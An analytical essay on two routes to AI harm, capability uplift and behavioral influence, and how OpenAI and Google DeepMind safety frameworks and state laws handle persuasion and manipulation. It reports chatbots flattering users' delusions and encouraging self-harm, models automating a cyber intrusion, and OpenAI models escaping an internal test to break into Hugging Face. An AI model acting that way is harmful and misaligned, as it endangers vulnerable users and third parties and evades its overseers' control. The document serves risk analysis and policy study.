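# Capability uplift and behavioral influence: two ways AI contributes to harm

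## Two ways an AI system can contribute to harm

An AI system can contribute to harm by enabling a person to do something they could not do before, or by changing what a person believes, feels or wants to do. AI safety researchers call the first capability uplift. The second has no settled name, but "behavioral influence" is broad enough to cover persuasion, flattery and emotional dependence. Developers, regulators and courts disagree about whether the same rules should cover both, partly because the terms are used loosely.

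An attacker may already want to break into a company's network but lack the skill to write code that would get past its defenses. If a model writes the code, the attacker's goal stays the same, but they can now achieve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, cites a similar real case. A developer disclosed in November 2025 that an intruder had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

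Suppose a man who has slept badly for weeks comes to believe that his mother and brother are plotting against him, and he tells a chatbot. The chatbot agrees, praises his perceptiveness and treats each new suspicion as further proof. It teaches him no technique, and if he later attacks his brother, he uses means he already had. A practitioner interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) described real chatbots whose makers wanted them to be supportive, not to radicalize anyone. As a result, a user who announced an attack got a reply like "Follow your dreams." *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when users voiced violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in only about a sixth of cases.

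In both examples, the AI contributes to harm by persuading or equipping a person. These two channels do not cover damage that an AI agent does on its own. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, describes one such case, in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

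### Uplift and its baseline

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the extra power to do harm that a person gains from a frontier model, "beyond what conventional tools already enable." Because uplift is measured against conventional tools, a model that repeats what a search engine would have found in ten minutes provides almost no uplift, however alarming the text looks.

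Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, U, which is how well people do a task with the model divided by how well they do it without. A U of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well. If people cannot do the task at all unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a "novel-capability flag" calling for the closest scrutiny. The ratio is comparable across very different tasks, but it doesn't show the starting point. U is 5 whether the chance of success rises from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 or from 20% to 100%.

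Outside safety research, "uplift" is a more neutral term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people who study human performance use it for any measurable gain in performance or output from AI access, regardless of use or risk.

The effect of capability uplift depends on each actor's baseline. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an actor's existing money, expertise, materials and contacts to the rungs already on a ladder. AI adds rungs, so the same model may bring a well-equipped laboratory up to the gate but leave a novice far below it.

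The baseline can also drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers compare their models with inconsistent and shifting reference points, including rivals' models, so absolute risk can rise without anyone noticing. Suppose each of five successive models gives attackers 1.3 times the ability its predecessor did. Each increase looks modest, but the fifth model gives attackers about 3.7 times their original ability.

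### The vocabulary of influence

Behavioral influence is any change in a person's beliefs, feelings, intentions or actions caused by interaction with an AI system or its output. Persuasion is narrower. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influence directed at changing a person's belief or behavior. This includes honest argument, or rational persuasion, in which a person gets relevant facts and sound reasons and changes their mind only if the case survives scrutiny.

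Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which plants false beliefs on purpose, is a special case. Coercion differs from manipulation because it forces a choice by removing the alternatives. The boundary between manipulation and honest persuasion is hard to apply in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about where it lies. Akbulut and colleagues count something as manipulation only if the manipulator circumvents reason deliberately, but it is unclear what "deliberately" would mean for a chatbot whose training merely rewarded it for pleasing people. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids this problem by also including unintended manipulative effects.

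The term "influence" has to include reinforcing what someone already believes, as well as persuading them of something new. The man who believed his relatives were plotting already held that belief when he came to the chatbot, and its replies strengthened it. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the usual definition to early observations that language models repeat back the answers a user prefers; the popular version now describes responses that favor the user's beliefs over the truth.

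That version fits the example poorly because the chatbot can't know what the relatives are up to. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a better-fitting definition, under which a reply is sycophantic if it affirms the user's beliefs or self-image in a way that reduces independent reasoning or appropriate correction, even if it contains no factual error. Warmth and empathy alone do not qualify, so the chatbot could say "that sounds frightening" without being sycophantic. Telling the user "you're right not to trust them" would be sycophantic even if the brother happens to be after the inheritance.

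Emotional reliance is attachment to or dependence on an AI system that displaces other relationships or harms well-being. The *International AI Safety Report* describes its severe form in clinical terms, as involving intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. Reliance and sycophancy often occur together, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy increases dependence. They are still distinct, because a person can come to depend on a chatbot that contradicts them daily.

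### A simple model of expected harm

Four quantities are enough to put the two channels in one frame:

Expected harm = users × probability that a user makes an attempt × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Uplift mainly raises the last two terms. The attacker with better code succeeds more often or can go after a bigger company. Influence mainly raises the second term, because it leads people to attempt things they otherwise wouldn't.

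Suppose a model has 100 million users, one in a million of them attempts some harmful act each year, and 5% of attempts succeed. These invented numbers give 100 attempts and 5 successes a year.

| Invented scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Uplift doubles the success rate | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Influence raises attempts by half | 150 | 5% | 7.5 |
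| Both | 150 | 10% | 15 |

Together, the two changes add 10 successes. Uplift alone would add 5, and influence alone would add 2.5. The remaining 2.5 come from the interaction between them, because each of the 50 additional attempts is 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. A developer who tests the channels separately and adds up the results will therefore miss a quarter of the increase.

How to divide those 2.5 is a matter of convention. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in a larger model. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Because the factors multiply, the paper works with logarithms, which makes each factor's share proportional to the logarithm of its own multiplier. Here,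 that method attributes log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase to uplift and 37% to influence. Splitting the interaction equally gives nearly the same answer, 62.5% and 37.5%.

Murray and colleagues' model, which follows the general method of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks). Across nine cyberattack scenarios, no single factor accounted for the rise in risk. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, and most come from language models used in place of experts, but they still give a reason not to look at success rates alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar equation, in which AI can also increase the number of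 attacks.

Other models hold the number of attempts constant. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) compute risk as the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average chance of success, given how much time would-be attackers are willing to invest. Uplift is the risk with the AI assistant minus the risk without it. They assume that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, so influence is zero by construction. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and argue that an evaluator can choose conservative values. An evaluator could set the number of attempts high enough to allow for some influence, but still could not tell from the result how much of the risk came from influence.

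### Where the simple model fails

The formula counts only harm from attempted attacks. A man who spends a year convinced that his family wants him dead is harmed even if he never attacks anyone, as is someone who drops their friends for a chatbot. Including these harms requires a second term: users × probability of such a condition × loss per case. If one user in 10,000 were affected (again an invented figure), that would be 10,000 people, compared with 5 successful attacks. Which total is worse depends on the size of the losses, and a single successful attack with a pathogen could outweigh all the rest.

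Akbulut and colleagues go further and hold that manipulation is always a process harm, even when it changes nobody's mind, because it fails to respect the target's ability to deliberate. They say outcome harm arises only if the manipulation succeeds and the change is bad for the person. A model built on expected losses does not naturally include a process harm that has no further effect, so anyone who accepts the idea has to account for it separately.

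A second failure is that new ability can itself prompt an attempt. Murray and colleagues point out that higher odds of success may attract attackers who would not have bothered before. In the invented example, if doubling the success rate also draws in 20 more attempts, successes rise to 12 instead of 10. The extra 2 come from a higher attempt rate, so they would be counted as influence even though no chatbot encouraged anyone. A rise in attempts is therefore weak evidence of influence unless we know why people made them.

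The table also assumes that the people whom influence brings in succeed as often as everybody else, which is unlikely. If the 50 additional attempts are poorly planned and only 1% succeed even with the model's help, the combined total is 10.5, barely above the total from uplift alone. But an assault on a relative at home takes no special skill, so most attempts might succeed. Uplift would then add little, and almost all the risk would depend on whether the person tries. The relative importance of uplift and influence therefore varies with the kind of harm, and a single average across all users can be badly misleading.

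### Influencing a user and equipping a persuader

A model that writes 500 fake comments for a propagandist provides capability uplift, because it makes the propagandist better at a task. The case resembles behavioral influence because the task is to change what people believe, but the model has not changed the propagandist's own mind. The same is true of a fraudster who asks a model for a more convincing email.

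The distinction affects what researchers should measure. When a propagandist uses AI, the baseline is what that person could have written without it. But a propagandist needs more than text. CSIS notes that AI can produce propaganda at scale without supplying the audience it needs to have an effect. A chatbot that influences its own user already has that audience, often for hours at a time.

Some cases involve both capability uplift and behavioral influence. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* described extremists who use bots with invented personas to build relationships and recruit. The recruiter gets uplift, and the person chatting with the bot is both its user and the target of its influence.

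### Capability, propensity and efficacy

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it behaves in a given way under stated conditions. In a capability evaluation, testers try hard to draw out the most a model can do. This suits the case of an attacker, who will also try hard. The risk to the man with the plotting relatives depends on how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use, because he was not trying to draw anything out of it.

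The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model capability with a standard curve from the theory of educational testing:

P(success) = σ(k(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, k the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1:

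P(success) ∝ σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In one example, a system must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even the slightest bias toward red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly. As u goes to infinity, the falling curve drops out, leaving the capability formula. In the paper's tests, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

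Sycophancy is one of the propensities they name, though not one of the four they tested. It fits the hump-shaped curve, since a chatbot that never agreed with anyone would contradict users who were right. So a developer can reasonably set an upper limit on a model's ability to help build a weapon, but the model's tendency to agree has to stay within a range that depends on the user and the situation.

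Uplift and influence each depend on both capability and propensity. A model that could write an attacker's code but reliably refuses gives the attacker little help, and refusal is a propensity. Influence depends partly on skill at persuasion, which is a capability. Influence also requires measuring efficacy, or how far a model's behavior changes what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy separately and found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. The model had a covert goal in both of their experimental conditions, so the results bear more directly on an operator who deliberately uses a chatbot to influence people than on a chatbot that drifts into agreeing with users by itself.

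### Who the victim is

Capability uplift is usually thought of as harming third parties, such as a company whose network goes down or the people a weapon reaches. Behavioral influence often puts the user at risk first, and may then endanger others. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) includes cases of harm to users and to others. Over six weeks of conversation with a chatbot, a Belgian father's anxiety developed into ideas of sacrificing himself, which the chatbot encouraged. A Florida man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia became convinced that his chatbot was sentient and that the company had killed it, and he became violent toward his father and the police. These accounts come from news reports and lawsuits, and they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

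Uplift can also harm the user. Someone who already intends to die and asks a model for a method is seeking the ability to act, whereas a reply that romanticizes death influences whether a person wants to die. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* counts replies that encourage self-harm together with replies that facilitate it. This is sensible for judging whether a chatbot is safe, but the combined figure doesn't separate uplift from influence. The law draws its own distinction between assisting an act and encouraging it.

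Where the intention came from also matters for classification. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates intentional from unintentional harm and counts misuse as intentional harm, where the user means to do harm and the developer does not. The network attacker fits this definition. If the man who believes his relatives are plotting attacks his brother, he also intends harm, so by this definition the case looks like misuse, though part of his intention may have formed in the conversation. Hoffmann allows that intentionality is a spectrum and that several mechanisms can operate at once. She also notes that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents, so a database of incidents will tend to miss them.

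## The case for limiting severe-risk frameworks to capability uplift

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for identifying severe risks in their most advanced models and choosing safeguards. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, hold back the release or, in the worst case, stop training. One position is that developers should reserve these frameworks for uplift and handle influence by other means, such as usage policies and monitoring. The clearest example is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), which removed persuasion from the risks that can block a release.

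People who hold this view can still think influence is harmful. They argue that a threshold is justified where a developer can test for the danger before release and the first disaster would be too harmful to wait for and learn from. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the harm may be out of control before anyone traces it. By contrast, when a chatbot flatters its users too much, people complain and the developer can change it the following week.

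Responding to a severe risk can disrupt a company's work. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach its highest threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its models had recently broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and expanded its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If a framework required all this whenever a model got better at writing op-eds, the company would soon look for ways to weaken the requirement.

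Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company was still using the April 2025 version on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the Critical threshold. The changes OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, and none of them would return persuasion to the framework.

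### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each from Low to Critical. It could deploy a model only if every rating was Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and it could continue developing one only if every rating was High or below.

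OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make widely available. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes effort, such as a long conversation on a doorstep or a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasion up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort.

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
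|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable outlet | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

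Most of this is capability uplift, even though the category is called persuasion. The reasons for the Medium rating concern what a campaigner or scammer gains from cheap, competent labor. The category also covered tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. It was poorly suited to cases like the man in the previous section, whose chatbot agreed that his relatives were plotting against him. A model needs very little persuasive skill to reinforce what someone already believes, so a Low rating would not have ruled out that harm. So when OpenAI removed the category in 2025, it gave up a check on helping people persuade others, and only incidentally a check on influencing users.

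The levels were also hard to use. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and didn't name anyone who would count as a country-wide change agent. Even with a good test, the deployment rule would have caused problems. A model that refuses a narrow set of questions about pathogens is still useful to nearly everyone. But persuasive writing is much of what advertisers, charities and lawyers want from a model, and a developer probably couldn't bring a High rating down to Medium without making the model worse at writing.

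### How OpenAI explained the removal

In Version 2, OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards for three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Research Categories cover capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI isn't ready to track, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with parts of model autonomy, to the Research Categories. Persuasion was the only one of the four original categories that OpenAI removed from the framework entirely.

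OpenAI gave several reasons for excluding persuasion risks. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already bars the use of its products to manipulate political views. The company also investigates misuse, including influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state bills for tracing where content came from. Its formal reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion." OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, also lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying among the measures that address these risks outside the framework.

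These substitutes address some problems better than others. A ban on political campaigning gives OpenAI grounds to close a propagandist's account, and provenance standards help readers identify AI-generated images. Neither helps someone who knows they are talking to a machine but trusts it anyway.

### The severity bar and the five criteria

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It acknowledges that many risks fall below this threshold and assigns them to its other safety work. The threshold is high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

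That definition can't explain the removal by itself, because the 2023 definition was nearly the same. It described catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals." The new definition replaced "many" with "thousands," but OpenAI had tracked persuasion under the old wording. The larger change was a set of five criteria, all of which a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. OpenAI has not explained which of the five persuasion fails. The judgments below come from comparing the wording of the criteria with each kind of harm, and several could reasonably go the other way.

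| Criterion | What it requires | Mass persuasion | Emotional harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Meets it | Arguable |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Arguable | Fails as worded |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that reaches the severity bar | Arguable | Arguable |
| Net new | An outcome that is out of reach, at that scale, cost or for that actor, with tools from about 2021 | Arguable | Arguable |
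| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Usually fails | Usually fails |

A causal path from mass persuasion to mass death is easy to describe. A government or militia could use a model to hold millions of tailored conversations that inflame an ethnic conflict, and thousands could die in the violence. The path depends on the choices of many people, each of whom could decide otherwise, but the criterion requires only that somebody can identify it.

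Persuasion risk is harder to measure than biological risk. OpenAI's biological tests follow the five stages of making a weapon, from ideation to release, so a model's failure at one stage is some evidence that a novice would get stuck there. Mass persuasion has no comparable sequence of steps. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes what someone tells a survey, but the effect of a campaign also depends on who sees it, whom they trust and what the other side is telling them. Developers also can't test the 2023 Critical level directly, because that would mean trying to talk people into acting against their own interests.

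Severity depends on which harms are counted, and OpenAI's threshold counts deaths, injuries and financial losses. A stolen election might cause none of these in the short run, so a harm that many people would call catastrophic can go uncounted. This objection does not apply at the 2023 Critical level, since a tool for controlling nation-states could plainly get thousands of people killed.

The "net new" criterion can cover propaganda, even though propaganda is very old, because OpenAI's wording includes outcomes that existing tools can't achieve at the same cost or for the same kind of actor. For example, in a campaign of a million half-hour conversations, human canvassers at $20 an hour would cost $10 million, while a model at five cents a conversation would cost $50,000 (both rates are invented). A state could already afford the canvassers, but a small extremist group could not, so the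 campaign would be new for that group.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the best reason to leave mass persuasion out. Opinion usually moves slowly, opponents can answer, and voters can remove a government they regret electing. The exceptions are events like a pogrom or a coup, where people need to hold a belief for only a few days. OpenAI has also applied the requirement leniently to AI self-improvement, which it tracks because of a "potentially irremediable" risk whose harmful consequences are hard to predict. By the same standard, persuasion would probably qualify at the Critical level.

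Emotional harm from a chatbot conversation may plausibly lead to one person's grave injury, but OpenAI's criterion concerns severe harm, which means thousands of people. Reaching that number requires adding up cases. At a hypothetical rate of one additional death a year for every 500,000 users, a chatbot with a billion users would contribute to 2,000 deaths a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to come from one event, so on a literal reading, emotional harm could meet the severity criterion.

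Flattery fits the measurement criterion less well, because the criterion calls for tests of capability and flattery is a matter of propensity. But the focus on capability looks more like a drafting choice than a principle. Two of OpenAI's Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, explicitly cover propensity as well as ability, so the company thinks a severe-risk framework can account for how a model tends to behave.

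Whether the harm is net new is a matter of degree. People fell into obsessive relationships and shared delusions long before chatbots, but in 2021 they did not have a companion as fluent as today's models, available at any hour for almost no money.

Each death is irremediable, but the criterion applies to the outcome as a whole. If 2,000 deaths are spread over a year, the developer could still prevent later ones after the first few, because it runs the model on its own servers and can alter it. This is the strongest reason for treating emotional harm differently from a pathogen, but it holds only if the developer notices in time. Among a billion people, tens of thousands die by suicide every year, so 2,000 more would be hard to see in mortality statistics. The developer would have to look for the cases in its own conversation logs.

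### Safeguards for a malicious user or a misaligned model

The framework's safeguards have the same focus. OpenAI considers separate protections for "two of the main ways" a severe risk can come about: a malicious user exploiting the model to cause harm, and a misaligned model causing harm autonomously.

A developer concerned about malicious users can try to show that the model refuses harmful tasks even when someone tries to trick it, that monitoring will catch abusers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. None of these safeguards would help the man with the plotting relatives. He isn't asking for anything a model would normally refuse, he isn't an abuser for monitoring to catch, and a background check might find nothing.

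To address the risk of a misaligned model, the developer can argue that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, that it follows instructions reliably, that its permissions keep it from doing damage, or that people and other AI systems oversee its actions. The first three arguments could hold for a chatbot that has no tools and does what its user wants, even if it agrees with every suspicion the user voices. OpenAI's value alignment argument comes closer to covering this case. It requires that a model consistently apply human values to avoid actions that cause harm, and a model that feeds a delusion arguably fails. But the signs of failure OpenAI names are behaviors like deception and scheming, and a model can be sycophantic without doing either.

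So a vulnerable user and a compliant model fall outside both cases. Critics can call this a gap, but a defender of the framework can reply that the problem is better handled elsewhere because the framework's requirements would do little to address it. For example, OpenAI requires security controls at the High level, including protection against model theft. Theft could be disastrous if the model can help design a weapon, but preventing it wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering people. OpenAI's separate mental-health safeguards are better suited to protecting these users.

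The reply is much weaker for mass persuasion. A propagandist is a malicious user as OpenAI uses the term, and refusals, monitoring and restricted access all apply. If persuasion doesn't belong in the framework, the reason has to be that its risks are too hard to measure or not severe enough.

### Catastrophic risk in state law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a similar limit with lower thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading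 the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident test matters a great deal for influence. If a chatbot contributed to 2,000 deaths in 2,000 separate conversations, each incident would involve only one death, far short of 50. A lawyer might argue that the release of one badly trained model was the incident, so the deaths should be counted together. But agreeing with a distressed user still isn't on the list of conduct.

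New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as requiring at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It did not say the harm had to come from a single incident, so in principle deaths from separate incidents could be counted together. But the harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting, with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm caused by someone who talks with a chatbot for weeks and then acts on the conversation fits neither route well. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

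European rules have pushed OpenAI the other way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples, but doesn't mention emotional dependence.

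OpenAI gives manipulation lighter treatment than the other risks on its list. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the others and sorts each into three tiers of model capability. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory." It argues that many manipulation risks are best addressed by watching how people use a model after release instead of testing the model beforehand. The approach's immaturity can't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. The company evidently thinks a provisional scale is useful for loss of control but not for manipulation. The new document does not replace the Preparedness Framework. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

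Anthropic also left persuasion out, for a more tentative reason. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024 and since replaced, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models might pose risks but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. This reasoning is easier to accept than a finding that persuasion doesn't qualify, because it leaves the question open for when the science improves.

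### Objections to removing persuasion

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies' safety policies closely, attacked the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz concedes that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, and that other parts of the company can handle Medium-level risks. The objection concerns the top of the old scale, where a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Content labels and media-literacy courses would be of little use against such a model, Mowshowitz argues, and society could not prepare for it even with warning. The post also says OpenAI should have kept responsibility for High-level persuasion. It quotes OpenAI's own o3 model, which called the company's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, though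 this output is not much evidence.

Mowshowitz makes a better argument when he points out that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. Evidence that today's models fall short of Critical persuasion is so no reason to stop checking. OpenAI defined its Critical cybersecurity threshold before any model reached it, so the company had a definition to test against when Astra approached that level. It currently has no equivalent threshold for persuasion.

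Defenders can answer that usage rules and monitoring do catch influence operations, which need accounts, audiences and repeated activity that investigators can spot. They can add that a threshold nobody knows how to test offers only the appearance of safety. Both are good arguments about today's propaganda. Monitoring after release is less reassuring in the Critical case, because a persuader might do great damage before anyone recognized the campaign. It also fails once someone steals the weights or a company publishes them, because the developer can no longer see how people use the model.

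Excluding persuasion completely looks odd given OpenAI's own categories. A capability needs only the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm to be a research category, even if it doesn't meet the five criteria. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests for these categories, so poor measurement is a reason to include persuasion among them. In one respect OpenAI already has, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed." But it has no category for a model's ability to manipulate a whole electorate, even though it counts the ability to manipulate an employee into handing over a password as part of a cyberattack.

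The case for a narrow framework is therefore strongest for emotional harm, because the existing safeguards suit it poorly and developers can correct a model after release. It is weakest for extreme persuasion by a malicious user, which would resemble the risks OpenAI already tracks if it could be measured. Google DeepMind has adopted a capability threshold for harmful manipulation on the assumption that it can be.

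## The case for treating manipulation as a dangerous capability

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treat a model that can change what large numbers of people believe and do as dangerous in the way that a model with weapons knowledge is. On this view, a developer should decide in advance how much of that ability calls for extra safeguards, and test for it before release.

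Unlike a human con artist, who can turn down a job, an equally skilled model works for whoever is running it. It can hold a million conversations at once, and anyone who steals a copy gets the skill too. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, describes how terrorist groups could use models to radicalize vulnerable people and how political operatives could use them to send personalized messages to hundreds of thousands of social media users.

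The comparison with weapons is imperfect. A nerve agent harms everyone who breathes enough of it, whereas a message that persuades one person may annoy another, and people who learn of a campaign can warn each other. Manipulation may also be several abilities rather than one. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that across nine Google DeepMind studies, a model's success in one domain did not predict its success in another. A model might be good at talking people into bad investments but poor at changing their minds about medicine, so one threshold may be too few. Weapons thresholds have the same problem, since Google DeepMind puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons under one threshold, though a model that understands viruses may know little about reactors.

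In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, but none for manipulation. It added one in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the addition as an application of the company's own research on how AI manipulates people. It didn't mention the European code, which had come out two months earlier and which Google had signed, but the code probably played a part.

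### The threshold, clause by clause

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines the manipulation threshold in one long sentence, and most of its clauses narrow the definition.

| Wording | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it" | The model has the ability, whether or not it normally uses it | How to tell a weak model from a badly tested one |
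| "systematically and substantially change" | Large changes that someone could produce reliably | How large, and in how many people |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Both, so a new opinion that nobody acts on is not enough | How to weigh a big change in one against a small change in the other |
| "in identified high stakes contexts" | Settings that someone has picked out in advance | Which settings |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | The target deals with the model directly | How long the interaction has to be |
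| "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | A credible path to very large harm | How much harm counts as severe |

The clause about interactions in Google DeepMind's threshold excludes much propaganda. If a propagandist has a model write 500 fake comments, the people who read them never interact with the model. OpenAI's 2023 category covered that case, since it rated models by how persuasive their content was. Google DeepMind's threshold better fits a recruiter whose bots befriend people and draw them into an extremist group.

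The word "additional" makes this both an uplift threshold and an influence threshold. Google DeepMind says in a footnote that it measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. This fixed baseline prevents the drift described earlier, in which each model looks only slightly worse than the last. But the drift can return when the company decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold. If other public models are similarly capable and have weak safeguards, the company may judge its own contribution to the risk to be low. Three companies with equally manipulative models could each justify a release by citing the other two companies' models.

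"Expected" harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a small chance of a disaster can qualify as severe. A 1% chance of contributing to violence that kills 100,000 people is 1,000 expected deaths. However, nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for "severe".

Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory." It calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and warns that both the threshold and its assessment of the risk may change substantially. The framework's process still applies to manipulation as it does to the other kinds of misuse.

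### What crossing the threshold would require

Google DeepMind sets an earlier "alert threshold," meant to show that a model may cross the actual threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model then crosses the actual threshold, the company must develop safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level) and get internal approval before releasing the model outside Google.

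These release requirements don't apply to further development or internal use, so Google could keep training a model it considered too manipulative to release. That is defensible if the danger comes from outsiders using the model to manipulate the public. But it leaves a smaller safety margin than OpenAI's 2023 rules, under which a Critical rating for persuasion would have stopped development.

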